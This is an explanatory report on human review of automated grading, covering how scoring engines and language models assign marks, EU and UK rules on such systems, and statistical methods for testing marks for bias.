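# Human oversight of automated grading, and whether it reduces prejudice in marks

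## How software assigns marks and where a person can check them

Automated scoring is the assignment of marks by software. It ranges from checking filled-in bubbles against a fixed answer key to having a large language model score an essay. Essay-scoring software now contributes to official results on state tests in Massachusetts and Texas, on the ACT (a US college admission test) and on New Zealand's national literacy assessment. Speed is a common motive. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the literacy assessment, returned results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024 through automated scoring and other changes, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

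All of these programmes involve people at some stage. A grading system has a human in the loop if a person can change an automated mark before it counts. How much that person protects a student depends on what the software has computed and how much of it the person can see and change.

### What the software computes

To mark a multiple-choice question, software compares the option the student picked with the answer key, the list of answers that earn credit. On paper, an optical scanner finds the student's choice by measuring how dark each printed bubble is; on screen, the test platform records a click. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the examinations regulator in England, Williamson points out that experts use their academic judgement when they write the question and the key. Marking the answers then requires no academic judgement. The same recorded choice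 always earns the same mark, so an error in the key applies to every student.

A text-entry item asks for a typed word, number or phrase, and the software matches what the student typed against a list of accepted answers. In Williamson's example, the answer is "oxygen", and the program gives one mark to everyone who typed the word and zero to everyone else. Examiners have to decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. Once they have decided, the program always gives the same answer the same mark. Ofqual (2024) does not count computer marking as artificial intelligence when human experts fix the rules and the system cannot go beyond them.

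No list of accepted answers can cover constructed responses, which range from a short explanation to an essay, so they have to be judged. Developers therefore usually collect responses that people have already marked and train a program to predict those marks. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes the engine that supplies one of the two scores on many ACT essays. The engine computes 39 numerical properties of each essay, called features. Williamson gives response length and vocabulary complexity as examples of what features can be. A statistical model fitted to 8,862 human-marked essays turns the 39 numbers into a decimal between about 1 and 6, and cut-offs turn the decimal into a whole mark.

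The team chose the cut-offs to copy the human distribution. If the first human rater gave 4 per cent of the training essays a mark of 1, the lowest 4 per cent of predictions also become 1s. This method makes the engine roughly as severe overall as the human raters, so their similar severity is little evidence of how the engine marks any particular group of students. Agreement on single essays is a harder test, and the engine does well on it. Over 5,128 new essays, it matched the first rater's mark for ideas and analysis 71.1 per cent of the time, while the two human raters matched each other 68.0 per cent of the time.

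Newer engines don't use hand-picked features. NZQA's own model starts from a language model that already encodes general patterns of English, which NZQA trains further on human-marked essays. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) examined this model for the New Zealand Council for Educational Research in *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*. Without hand-picked features, nobody can read off which properties of an essay produced its mark. With either design, the engine is trained to match human marks, so any prejudice in those marks can pass into it.

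Williamson says that the same essay always gets the same mark from engines built on chosen features and from neural networks that developers train from scratch, but "not necessarily" from language models with further training, the kind used in New Zealand. NZQA retrains its model after each round of assessments, so an essay could also get slightly different marks from the May version and the one that follows it.

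A general-purpose large language model can also mark without any human-marked examples. The user sends it the essay and a rubric (a description of what earns each mark), and the model generates a mark by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Human judgement enters only through the rubric and the instructions. Without a set of human marks to learn from, the model cannot pick up prejudice from them, but it can still carry over prejudice from the text its developer trained it on, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

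These models can give the same work different marks when they grade it again. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven current models grade data science projects against a 26-item rubric, and had the same model grade the same final project three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and were identical for only 12 per cent of projects. The projects were long and written by other models, so these figures may not apply to a one-page essay.

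Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran twelve somewhat older models on 977 Brazilian practice essays and found that temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between repeated scorings, depending on the model. Changing the model version disrupted the marks far more than chance did. One update lowered marks for the same essays, under the same rubric, by an average of 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that uses such a model through an online service may not be told when the version changes.

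### Where a person can stand

A human marker can set the mark while the software produces its own in the background. If the two marks differ widely, the script goes to a second person. Ofqual does not allow AI as the sole marker of students' work, but it sees opportunities for using AI to check human marking in this way.

A person can also review the mark after the software has assigned it, looking at the script and the automated mark together and then accepting or changing the mark. A change is called an override. Most people probably picture this kind of review when they hear "human oversight", and it has three well-known weaknesses. Anchoring happens when seeing a number shifts a person's own judgement towards it, as when a teacher who would have given an essay 11 sees the automated mark of 14 and settles on 13. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability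 justifies, as when a reviewer notices a real fault in the essay but assumes the automated mark already accounts for it. Rubber-stamping means approving automated marks without an examination that could have changed them.

A reviewer who rubber-stamps a mark may not have read the essay at all, unlike an anchored reviewer, who may have read every word. Williamson cites a legal argument that a decision is still made by the machine if a person approves it without scrutiny. She also notes that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of the work they check is correct.

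An independent second marker avoids the first of these problems by never seeing the machine's score. Wood and colleagues explain that the ACT adds two raters' scores if they are within one point of each other. If they are further apart, a third rater reads the essay and that rater's score stands. Government Technology reported that New Jersey began pairing one human with one automated scorer around 2016, with a second human for large discrepancies. Massachusetts uses the same pairing for every grade 10 essay, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE). The drawback is cost, since a person must mark every script in full.

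Having people score only the scripts that the software flags is cheaper than having them score every script. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that the engine used in Texas attaches a code to responses that contain only a few words, repeat themselves, copy the reading passage, use another language, or have a vocabulary unlike that of the responses used to program it. Two trained people then score each of these, and the human score becomes the official one. If the software gives an essay the wrong mark but doesn't flag it, nobody checks it.

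An auditor who checks samples can find some of those. The auditor mainly judges the software, and correcting individual students' marks is secondary. In Massachusetts, the software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and DESE has people mark 10 per cent of responses again, a check called a read-behind. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25 per cent of constructed responses to human scorers and uses their scores to monitor the engine during scoring.

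In the last position, a person judges appeals, looking at a mark after a student or school has challenged it. Williamson reports a continuing debate over whether people should review automated decisions by default or only when somebody contests them. If appeals are the only check, students have to notice that something is wrong, and presumably some are much better placed to do that than others.

### One essay and one answer sheet

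New Zealand's writing assessment combines several of these positions. A student types an essay in answer to the first of two questions, and the system must pass the full text to the model before scoring. This step can fail. In data from 2025, Dong and colleagues found six essays on which the model and the human marker differed by more than two points on a four-point scale, and traced the differences to text that had been cut off or lost in transfer.

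The model then scores four elements of the writing (accuracy, content, language and structure), each from 0 to 4, to two decimal places. Suppose our student gets 2.40, 2.80, 2.60 and 2.70, which makes 10.50 out of 16. The final grade is either Achieved or Not Achieved. If the result is close to the boundary between them, the essay goes to a human marker, who does not see the machine's scores. The essay also goes to a human marker if the model has flagged low confidence in its own score, for instance because the response is very short or repetitive.

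Suppose the human marker gives 2, 2, 3 and 2, a total of 9. NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* states that the human result overrides the automated one wherever they differ, and that about 40 per cent of assessments are near the boundary. In the first live round, in May 2025, NZQA had 43 experienced markers score 20,128 responses in this way. If our student's essay had been far from the boundary and free of flags, the machine's mark would most likely have stood without anyone reading the essay. Human markers do all the marking for students who write on paper.

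Marking an answer sheet takes far fewer steps. The scanner records B for question 7, the key lists C, and the program enters a zero. A person who marked the sheet again with the same key would enter the same zero. Human work is useful earlier, when experts write the question and its key, and later, when they look at how students as a whole answered it. NZQA, which has machine-marked its on-screen reading assessments since 2021, analyses how each question performed before it sets the minimum score for a pass.

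### Two ways to measure prejudice in marks

Software has no attitudes, so prejudice in automated grading can be measured only by its effect on marks. That effect takes two forms.

Differential treatment means giving identical work different marks because of a sign of who wrote it, such as a name. Suppose a university submits 200 essays to a marking system twice, changing only the name on each essay. The essays average 14.0 out of 20 with the first set of names and 13.4 with the second. Only the names changed, so they caused the 0.6-point gap if it is too large to be chance.

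Differential error means that marks stray from a trusted reference mark by different amounts, on average, for different groups. Here the essays are real ones by different students, and the reference might come from a panel of senior examiners. For example:

| | Average reference mark | Average machine mark | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.0 | 11.8 | −0.2 |
| Group B | 10.0 | 9.2 | −0.8 |

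The machine gives both groups lower marks than the reference does, and the shortfall is 0.6 of a mark larger for group B. The machine did not create the two-mark difference between the groups in the reference column, which may reflect unequal schooling or unfairness in the reference itself.

A system can easily show differential error without differential treatment. An engine that receives only the text of an essay cannot use the student's name to set the mark. But it may still deduct too much for spelling, or for phrases common among students who grew up with another language, and so give one group lower marks than the fair ones senior examiners gave the same essays.

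A language model can also treat names differently without producing an average error for the students who have them. It might add half a mark when it receives a certain kind of name and undervalue the typical style of the same students by half a mark. Their average error would be zero, but the name test would still detect the half mark. Comparison with reference marks also hides differential treatment when the reference marks contain it. If the examiners and the machine both take half a mark off for the same names, their marks can match perfectly.

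Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared the New Zealand model's marks with blind human marks from May 2026 and found that the model's were 0.07 of a point lower on average. Agreement with the human markers did not differ substantially by gender, by socioeconomic group, or between Māori or Pacific students and others. This comparison tests whether the model errs differently for different groups, although the scripts were selected for human marking, many of them near the boundary, rather than sampled at random. It cannot show whether the human marks were themselves prejudiced. In the earlier review, Dong and colleagues remarked that the model appeared to replicate what was already in the human-marked data.

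A person who reviews the software's marks may recognise good work that it undervalued, and so reduce differential error. But a reviewer who can see the student's name can also introduce differential treatment, even when the software never had the name.

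## Why human review is asked for and what the rules require

Schools and regulators ask for human review for several reasons besides reducing prejudice. Each purpose requires a somewhat different kind of review, so a school that sets up review for one may not achieve the others.

### The case for human review

A person can give credit for a valid answer that nobody foresaw. Suppose a biology question asks why a plant survived for months in a sealed jar. The expected answer is about photosynthesis and respiration, but one student works out from the printed measurements that air must have leaked in. An engine that predicts marks from earlier responses has probably had no such answer in its training data, and may give it the same low mark as the wrong answers it resembles. A biology teacher can check the measurements and see that the student is right. A general-purpose language model might manage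 this too, so the argument is strongest for engines trained on past marks. Williamson notes that questions which leave students more freedom draw a wider range of responses and are harder to mark consistently. Human flexibility is therefore most useful on questions where human markers are also more likely to disagree.

People can also notice gross failures. When a transfer fault removed text from a few New Zealand essays, anyone comparing them with the originals would have noticed the missing text. Reviewers need the originals because a truncated copy can look like a short essay. How much they must read depends on the failure. They should be able to detect that a new model version lowers every mark by reading a few dozen scripts, but somebody has to open a particular student's essay to discover that the system lost half of it.

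A human marker can give reasons for a mark and be held responsible for it. Williamson describes current models as black boxes whose particular outputs even experts struggle to explain, and says the methods developed to explain them can mislead. A language model will write a fluent justification for a mark, but the justification may not describe what produced it. People also make up reasons afterwards, so a teacher's explanation is imperfect evidence too. But a teacher has to defend the mark to the student, and a head of department can retrain a teacher whose marks aren't justified. An institution could get part of this benefit without having a person read every script, by naming someone responsible for the system's marks.

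The need for a person is even clearer in appeals. If a student complains and the school only runs the software again, nobody has considered the student's objection, whatever the new mark is. This argument requires human review only for contested marks, but the reviewers must still be able to mark well. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking, and an exam board that stopped employing markers would eventually have nobody competent to hear appeals.

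Finally, a reviewer may correct bias by recognising good work that the software undervalued. This works only if the reviewer is fairer than the software on the essays it marks unfairly. That isn't guaranteed when the software learned from marks given by people similar to the reviewer, and only experiments can show whether reviewers are fairer in practice.

### The case against it

If an exam board has 20,000 essays and human reviewers spend four minutes on each, the review takes about 1,330 hours. Williamson says it is difficult to add human review without cancelling the efficiency gains that motivated automation. Students are also worse off when review delays their results.

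Reviewers can also add inconsistency. On the ACT, two human raters agreed with each other slightly less often than the engine agreed with the first of them. When a reviewer overrides a mark, the result depends partly on which reviewer the student got. An engine can still be consistently wrong, for instance by undervaluing the same style of writing every time. But overrides help only if they correct more marks than they make wrong, which is hard when most marks are already right. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 marks wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those but wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 900 correct marks, which is 45, then 105 marks are wrong after the review.

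The objection I would expect a sceptical parent to raise is false assurance.

If a school tells parents that a teacher checks every mark, parents have less reason to look for errors. The supplier may test its software less because it expects teachers to catch mistakes, while the teachers assume that the supplier has tested it. If the teachers then approve marks without checking them, students may be worse off than if everyone knew that nobody reviewed the marks. This objection applies to review that exists only in name, and it doesn't hold if the school can show that its reviewers find errors.

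The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* makes a related case for rules in proportion to risk. The association is a professional body whose community includes exam boards and technology suppliers, so many of its members would gain from lighter regulation. It accepts strong safeguards where AI materially influences students' results, but wants regulators to distinguish between systems that determine results, those that make recommendations to people, and those that support assessment without evaluating individual students. It adds that regulated exams already have examiner training, moderation, statistical monitoring, audit trails and appeals. Those controls can find faults that a person reading one script at a time would miss. But a single school that buys a grading tool has few of these controls, and a recommended mark can pull the teacher's own mark towards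 it. European regulators have so far treated recommended marks much like final ones.

### Which grading systems the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates grading software mainly when it counts as "high-risk". High-risk systems are allowed, but they must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Whether a grading tool is high-risk depends on whether it is an AI system, what its supplier intends it for, and whether an exemption applies.

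Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes software that only follows rules set by people. An essay-marking engine trained on thousands of marked essays infers in this sense, and so does a large language model.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 3(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or counts towards one. They exclude formative assessment, which is meant to help students improve. Even a ten-minute quiz is summative if its marks count towards the final grade.

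A court could read the Act more broadly than the Commission does. Point 3(b) includes cases where the outcomes "steer the learning process", but the Commission's draft guidelines leave out adaptive software that adjusts the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

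The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples:

| Software | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports with grades, which the teacher uses when deciding final grades | High-risk |
| Gives students feedback on pronunciation that teachers don't use for grading | Not high-risk |
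| Calculates a weighted average of grades already awarded | Exempt |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' marking for a person to investigate | Exempt |
| Checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording and suggests revisions | Exempt |

Software that only proposes grades is classified as high-risk even if a teacher approves every grade. The European Commission reasons that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight, so a supplier cannot avoid the classification by promising oversight.

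Under Article 6(3), a supplier can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. It does not count assigning a score as a narrow procedural task, or recommending a result for a particular case as preparatory work.

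The grade calculator qualifies because it only does arithmetic on grades already awarded. The tool that reviews marking patterns qualifies because it runs after the teacher has finished marking. In the Commission's example, a teacher who has always given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The tool flags the change, and a person investigates and decides whether to adjust the grades.

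None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. In the Commission's recruitment example, a tool that checks recruiters' decisions for deviations does not qualify for the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters. By the same logic, a school that used the marking-pattern tool to appraise its teachers would probably lose the exemption.

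An engine that marks every script in the background to check the human marker is a harder case. The Commission allows a tool to compare decisions with earlier ones, but not to derive criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. An engine trained on past marks arguably does the latter. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a grading system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission assesses the parts together.

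Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the supplier's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could apply to a school that tells its staff to set final grades with a chatbot sold for general office work.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

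To oversee automated grading, a reviewer needs at least the student's work, the rubric, a way to change the mark, and information about the kinds of answer the system grades badly. A screen that shows only a mark and an "approve" button would hardly be enough. Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand, since they can know about it and still give in to it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, here the school or exam board using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to review every mark. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for grades.

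The deployer must tell students that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, a student significantly affected by such a decision has the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final template and report the results to the market surveillance authority.

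The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. They will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared.

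The same regulation makes it easier to test marks for bias. A school can't check whether a system makes more errors for students of one ethnic group without knowing which students belong to that group, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally gave only suppliers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using this data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that basis to deployers, such as schools, but only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to strict safeguards.

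### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR largely unaffected. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, so the GDPR covers them.

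Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A final exam result that decides university entry very plausibly has such effects, while a practice quiz does not. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

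An exam board can therefore involve a person before the mark counts, or rely on an exception and provide a person afterwards. In the first case, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, according to European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A teacher who approves 120 essay marks in ten minutes has the authority and probably the competence to change them, but has not considered the essays.

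The Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay debts, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender would not know how the score arose and the agency would deny having decided anything.

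This suggests that a supplier's mark could be the real decision in grading if teachers adopt it almost automatically. The analogy is imperfect because a grading supplier usually processes data on the school's behalf, so the school remains responsible and the gap that worried the court is smaller. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that teachers defer to the software, since it may be right most of the time. The school would need evidence that its reviewers examine the students' work.

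The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR and lets organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means more freely than in the EU, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as such involvement. Organisations that automate significant decisions must inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. For ordinary data, UK privacy law therefore leaves room for fully automated marking with a person available on request.

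### Ofqual's rule in England

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set exams and issue qualifications, to confirm that using AI as the sole marker for regulated qualifications in England breaks its rules. The rules cover GCSEs and A levels (the main school exams at 16 and 18) and many vocational qualifications, but not a teacher's own classroom tests or university degrees.

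Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, so no AI system can meet this requirement, however accurate it is, unless Ofqual changes or reinterprets it. Ofqual also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks as reasons for caution. Better evidence could answer those concerns. The caution reflects the scale of the system, with about 240 awarding organisations and 11 million certificates a year.

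It is still unclear how much human involvement is enough. Williamson extends the ban to AI as the primary marker, and says a key regulatory question is what type and degree of human involvement accountability requires. An awarding organisation could not safely assume that it complied just by having a person click through AI marks. If the rules ever allowed AI to mark first, Williamson says possible models include second marking of all or some responses, or having experts only monitor the statistics. She also finds that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and wants evidence for each qualification, its students and its types of question.

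### What the rules mean for multiple-choice tests

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "scoring of exams" as an example of a high-risk use, but the Act applies only to AI systems. It most likely does not cover a program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key, because the program follows a rule set by people. The same goes for a program that matches typed answers against a fixed list of accepted ones.

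Ofqual also does not count fixed marking rules set by human experts as AI, based on a UK government paper that describes AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". Its ban on AI as sole marker therefore does not stop an awarding organisation from marking multiple-choice papers entirely by computer.

The rules apply differently when a model decides which answers earn credit. Suppose a school gives a language model the questions and the students' choices but no answer key, and the model works out the right answers itself. If the marks count towards a grade, the system evaluates learning outcomes by inference and is high-risk under the Commission's draft. The same applies to a model that judges whether a typed answer that isn't on the accepted list means the same as one that is. Neither model could be the sole marker in a regulated English qualification.

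Some systems combine a language model with a fixed answer key. For example, the model might draft the key, and teachers might then work through every question and decide the final answers before the test. The marking then follows a fixed rule, and there is a good case for treating it as non-AI if the teachers actually decided each answer. If they adopted the draft without reading it, it is hard to say that human experts set the key.

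A scanner might also use a trained model to read handwritten letters or crossed-out bubbles. Turning unstructured data into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task, so an exemption is plausible but not certain. A misread letter changes the mark directly, and the Commission denies exemptions to components whose joint output materially influences a decision.

A test's purpose can also bring it under the Act. The European Commission classes an AI system as high-risk if it uses multiple-choice answers to recommend whether a new student belongs in a beginner or an advanced class, even if the individual questions are marked with a fixed answer key. Such a system falls under point 3(c), which covers decisions about the appropriate level of education.

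Article 22 of the GDPR has no such threshold, because it covers automated processing of any kind. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has used a multiple-choice exam marked by computer against preset pass marks as an example of automated decision-making. A licensing exam that passes or fails people this way can therefore fall outside the AI Act but still be subject to the rules on automated decisions. If a candidate then asks for human intervention, rechecking the answer sheet against the same key can only catch a misread answer. Whoever handles the request also needs the authority to change the key or withdraw the question, and to correct the marks of everyone else who answered it.

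## How to measure bias in machine marks and in human marks

Whether human review can make marks fairer depends on how fair the software and the reviewers are. A school can measure both with the same tests for differential treatment and differential error.

### Identical work under different names

To test a grading system for differential treatment, a school makes copies of real scripts, changing only the name on each copy. It submits each copy in a fresh session and in random order, with the same model version and instructions that will mark the real students. For every script, it subtracts the mark under one name from the mark under the other, then averages these differences. The school doesn't need to know what mark a script deserves, because it only compares copies of the same script.

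Having a language model mark a few scripts many times averages out the variation between runs, but the measured bias may depend on which scripts were chosen. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three current models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) rated the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six filenames. With "Chen" in the filename instead of "Sergey", the average rating across the four texts was 0.05 lower for Claude and Gemini, and the same for GPT. But Gemini rated a sample exam answer 0.24 higher for Chen and a book excerpt 0.35 lower.

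The 152 repeats gave a precise result for each of the four texts but very little information about how the models would treat a fifth. A school should therefore spend its budget on adding scripts before adding repeats, as Popov did in a second study with 90 texts and 12 ratings of each version. It should also check how much the effect varies between scripts, because some students can lose a third of a point even when the average effect is zero.

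Bias against a writing style is harder to test for than bias against names, because changing the style changes the essay itself. Someone has to decide which changes the rubric tells markers to ignore. Informal wording arguably shouldn't matter in a history essay marked for its argument, but grammar is part of what an English exam measures. It helps if teachers mark both versions. If they also give the rewritten essay a lower mark, either the rewriting damaged the argument or the teachers share the machine's bias against the style, and someone has to read the pairs of essays to find out which.

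### Errors compared between groups

To measure differential error, the school needs real scripts, a reference mark for each, and a record of each student's group. The reference marks should come from markers who can see neither the student's name nor the machine's mark. The school then subtracts the reference mark from the machine mark on each script and averages the differences within each group.

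To compare tests with different scales, researchers use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the average machine mark minus the average reference mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. In the earlier example, the engine marked group A 0.2 too low on average and group B 0.8 too low. If the marks have a standard deviation of 4, the SMD is −0.05 for group A and −0.20 for group B, a gap of 0.15. If the groups are the same size, the SMD for all students together is −0.125.

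Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how well two sets of marks agree on individual scripts. For each script, you square the difference between the two marks, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. You add up the squares and compare the total with what you would expect if somebody shuffled the same marks at random:

QWK = 1 − (observed total ÷ total expected by chance)

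Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a language model mark 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants, and compared its marks with the official ones in three bands (low, medium and high). The squared disagreements add up to 2,693, while randomly shuffling the marks would give about 9,048, so QWK is 1 − 2,693/9,048, or 0.70.

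Many testing programmes take their tolerances from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xi and Breyer. (This is a different Williamson from the author of the Ofqual paper.) Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the main ones:

- QWK between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
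- It should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers.
- The SMD between machine and human marks should be below 0.15 in either direction.

The 2012 framework has a stricter limit of 0.10 for subgroups of students. The engine in the example would pass overall with 0.125 but fail for group B with 0.20, so a supplier who reports only the overall figure can hide the problem. QWK is even less sensitive to the problem, since a gap of 0.10 standard deviations between two equal groups lowers it by only about 0.001.

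If the marks decide who passes, the school should also compare each group's mistakes at the pass mark. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) uses equalised odds, which requires that students who deserve a high score are equally likely to get one whatever their group, and that students who don't deserve one are equally likely to get one by mistake. An engine can have a small average gap between groups and still fail this test if its errors cluster near the pass mark. Multiple-choice questions need a different statistic, differential item functioning, because the scoring program makes no judgement that could differ between groups.

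### How many scripts it takes

Machine and human marks differ on single scripts for many reasons unrelated to groups, and this scatter hides small gaps. Suppose a school wants to detect a gap of 0.10 standard deviations, and the machine-minus-human differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, in the same units. You would expect that much scatter if machine and human marks are equally spread out and correlate at 0.82. The school accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of scripts it needs in each group is:

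n = 2 × 0.6² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 565

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 2 is there because the averages of both groups are uncertain. The number rises quickly for smaller gaps and for engines that agree less well with people:

| Gap to detect (standard deviations) | Scripts per group if marks correlate at 0.82 | Scripts per group if marks correlate at 0.70 |
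|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,260 | 3,770 |
| 0.10 | 565 | 940 |
| 0.20 | 141 | 235 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 38 |

A reviewer who reads thirty scripts cannot reliably detect a gap of 0.10 standard deviations. With fifteen scripts from each group, the chance of a statistically significant result is about 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if there is no gap. The gap would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the reviewer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. These figures assume that the reviewer marks every script blind and calculates the averages. Someone who just reads the scripts and forms an impression would presumably do worse.

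A school can't solve the problem of small groups by spending more. Even with unlimited scripts from everyone else, it needs about 283 from the smaller group to detect a gap of 0.10. A school with 40 students who are learning English has to pool its data with other schools or over several years, or rely on the supplier's evidence. If it tests only its own 40 and finds "no significant difference", it has learned only that the gap isn't very large.

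Overall harshness is much easier to detect than a gap between groups. If an engine marks everyone half a standard deviation too low, about a dozen scripts are enough to show it. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five models with downloadable weights score essays from three collections. The models often marked grammar and writing conventions more harshly than people did, and very small samples were often enough to show this. They recommend measuring such an offset and correcting for it, but adding the same amount to every essay's mark does not change the gap between groups.

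Name tests also need fewer scripts, because differences in quality between scripts cancel out. If the difference between a script's marks under two names has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 scripts are enough to detect an effect of 0.10. A school that can run only one test could start with a name test, although it would not show how the software treats different ways of writing.

### What studies of machines have found

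The best-known study, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a large testing organisation, had GPT-4o score 13,121 American school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. According to The Hechinger Report, the model's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for human raters. The model marked Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 lower. Neither the model nor the raters knew the students' ethnicity.

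Part of the extra loss may arise because GPT-4o rarely gives the top mark. It gave a 6 to only three essays, while the human raters gave a 6 to 732. Asian American students had the highest human marks, so this would lower their marks the most even if nothing else about their writing affected the model. According to The Hechinger Report, an older ETS engine called e-rater erred in the opposite direction. In a 2012 study, it overmarked TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because it gave credit for memorised paragraphs that human raters recognised as off-topic. An older system's errors are therefore not a safe guide to which way a new one will err.

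Later studies have looked more at language background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays from the same collection and guess each writer's gender and first-language background in separate sessions. Gender made almost no difference to the scores. Among essays where the model guessed the language background correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, the error hardly differed between the two groups.

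This doesn't prove that the model recognises non-native writers and treats them differently. The non-native writers it recognises are probably those whose English is most unusual, and their essays may be harder to score. The model was also right about whether a writer was native only about 82 per cent of the time. Guessing "native" every time would have done better, because 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers.

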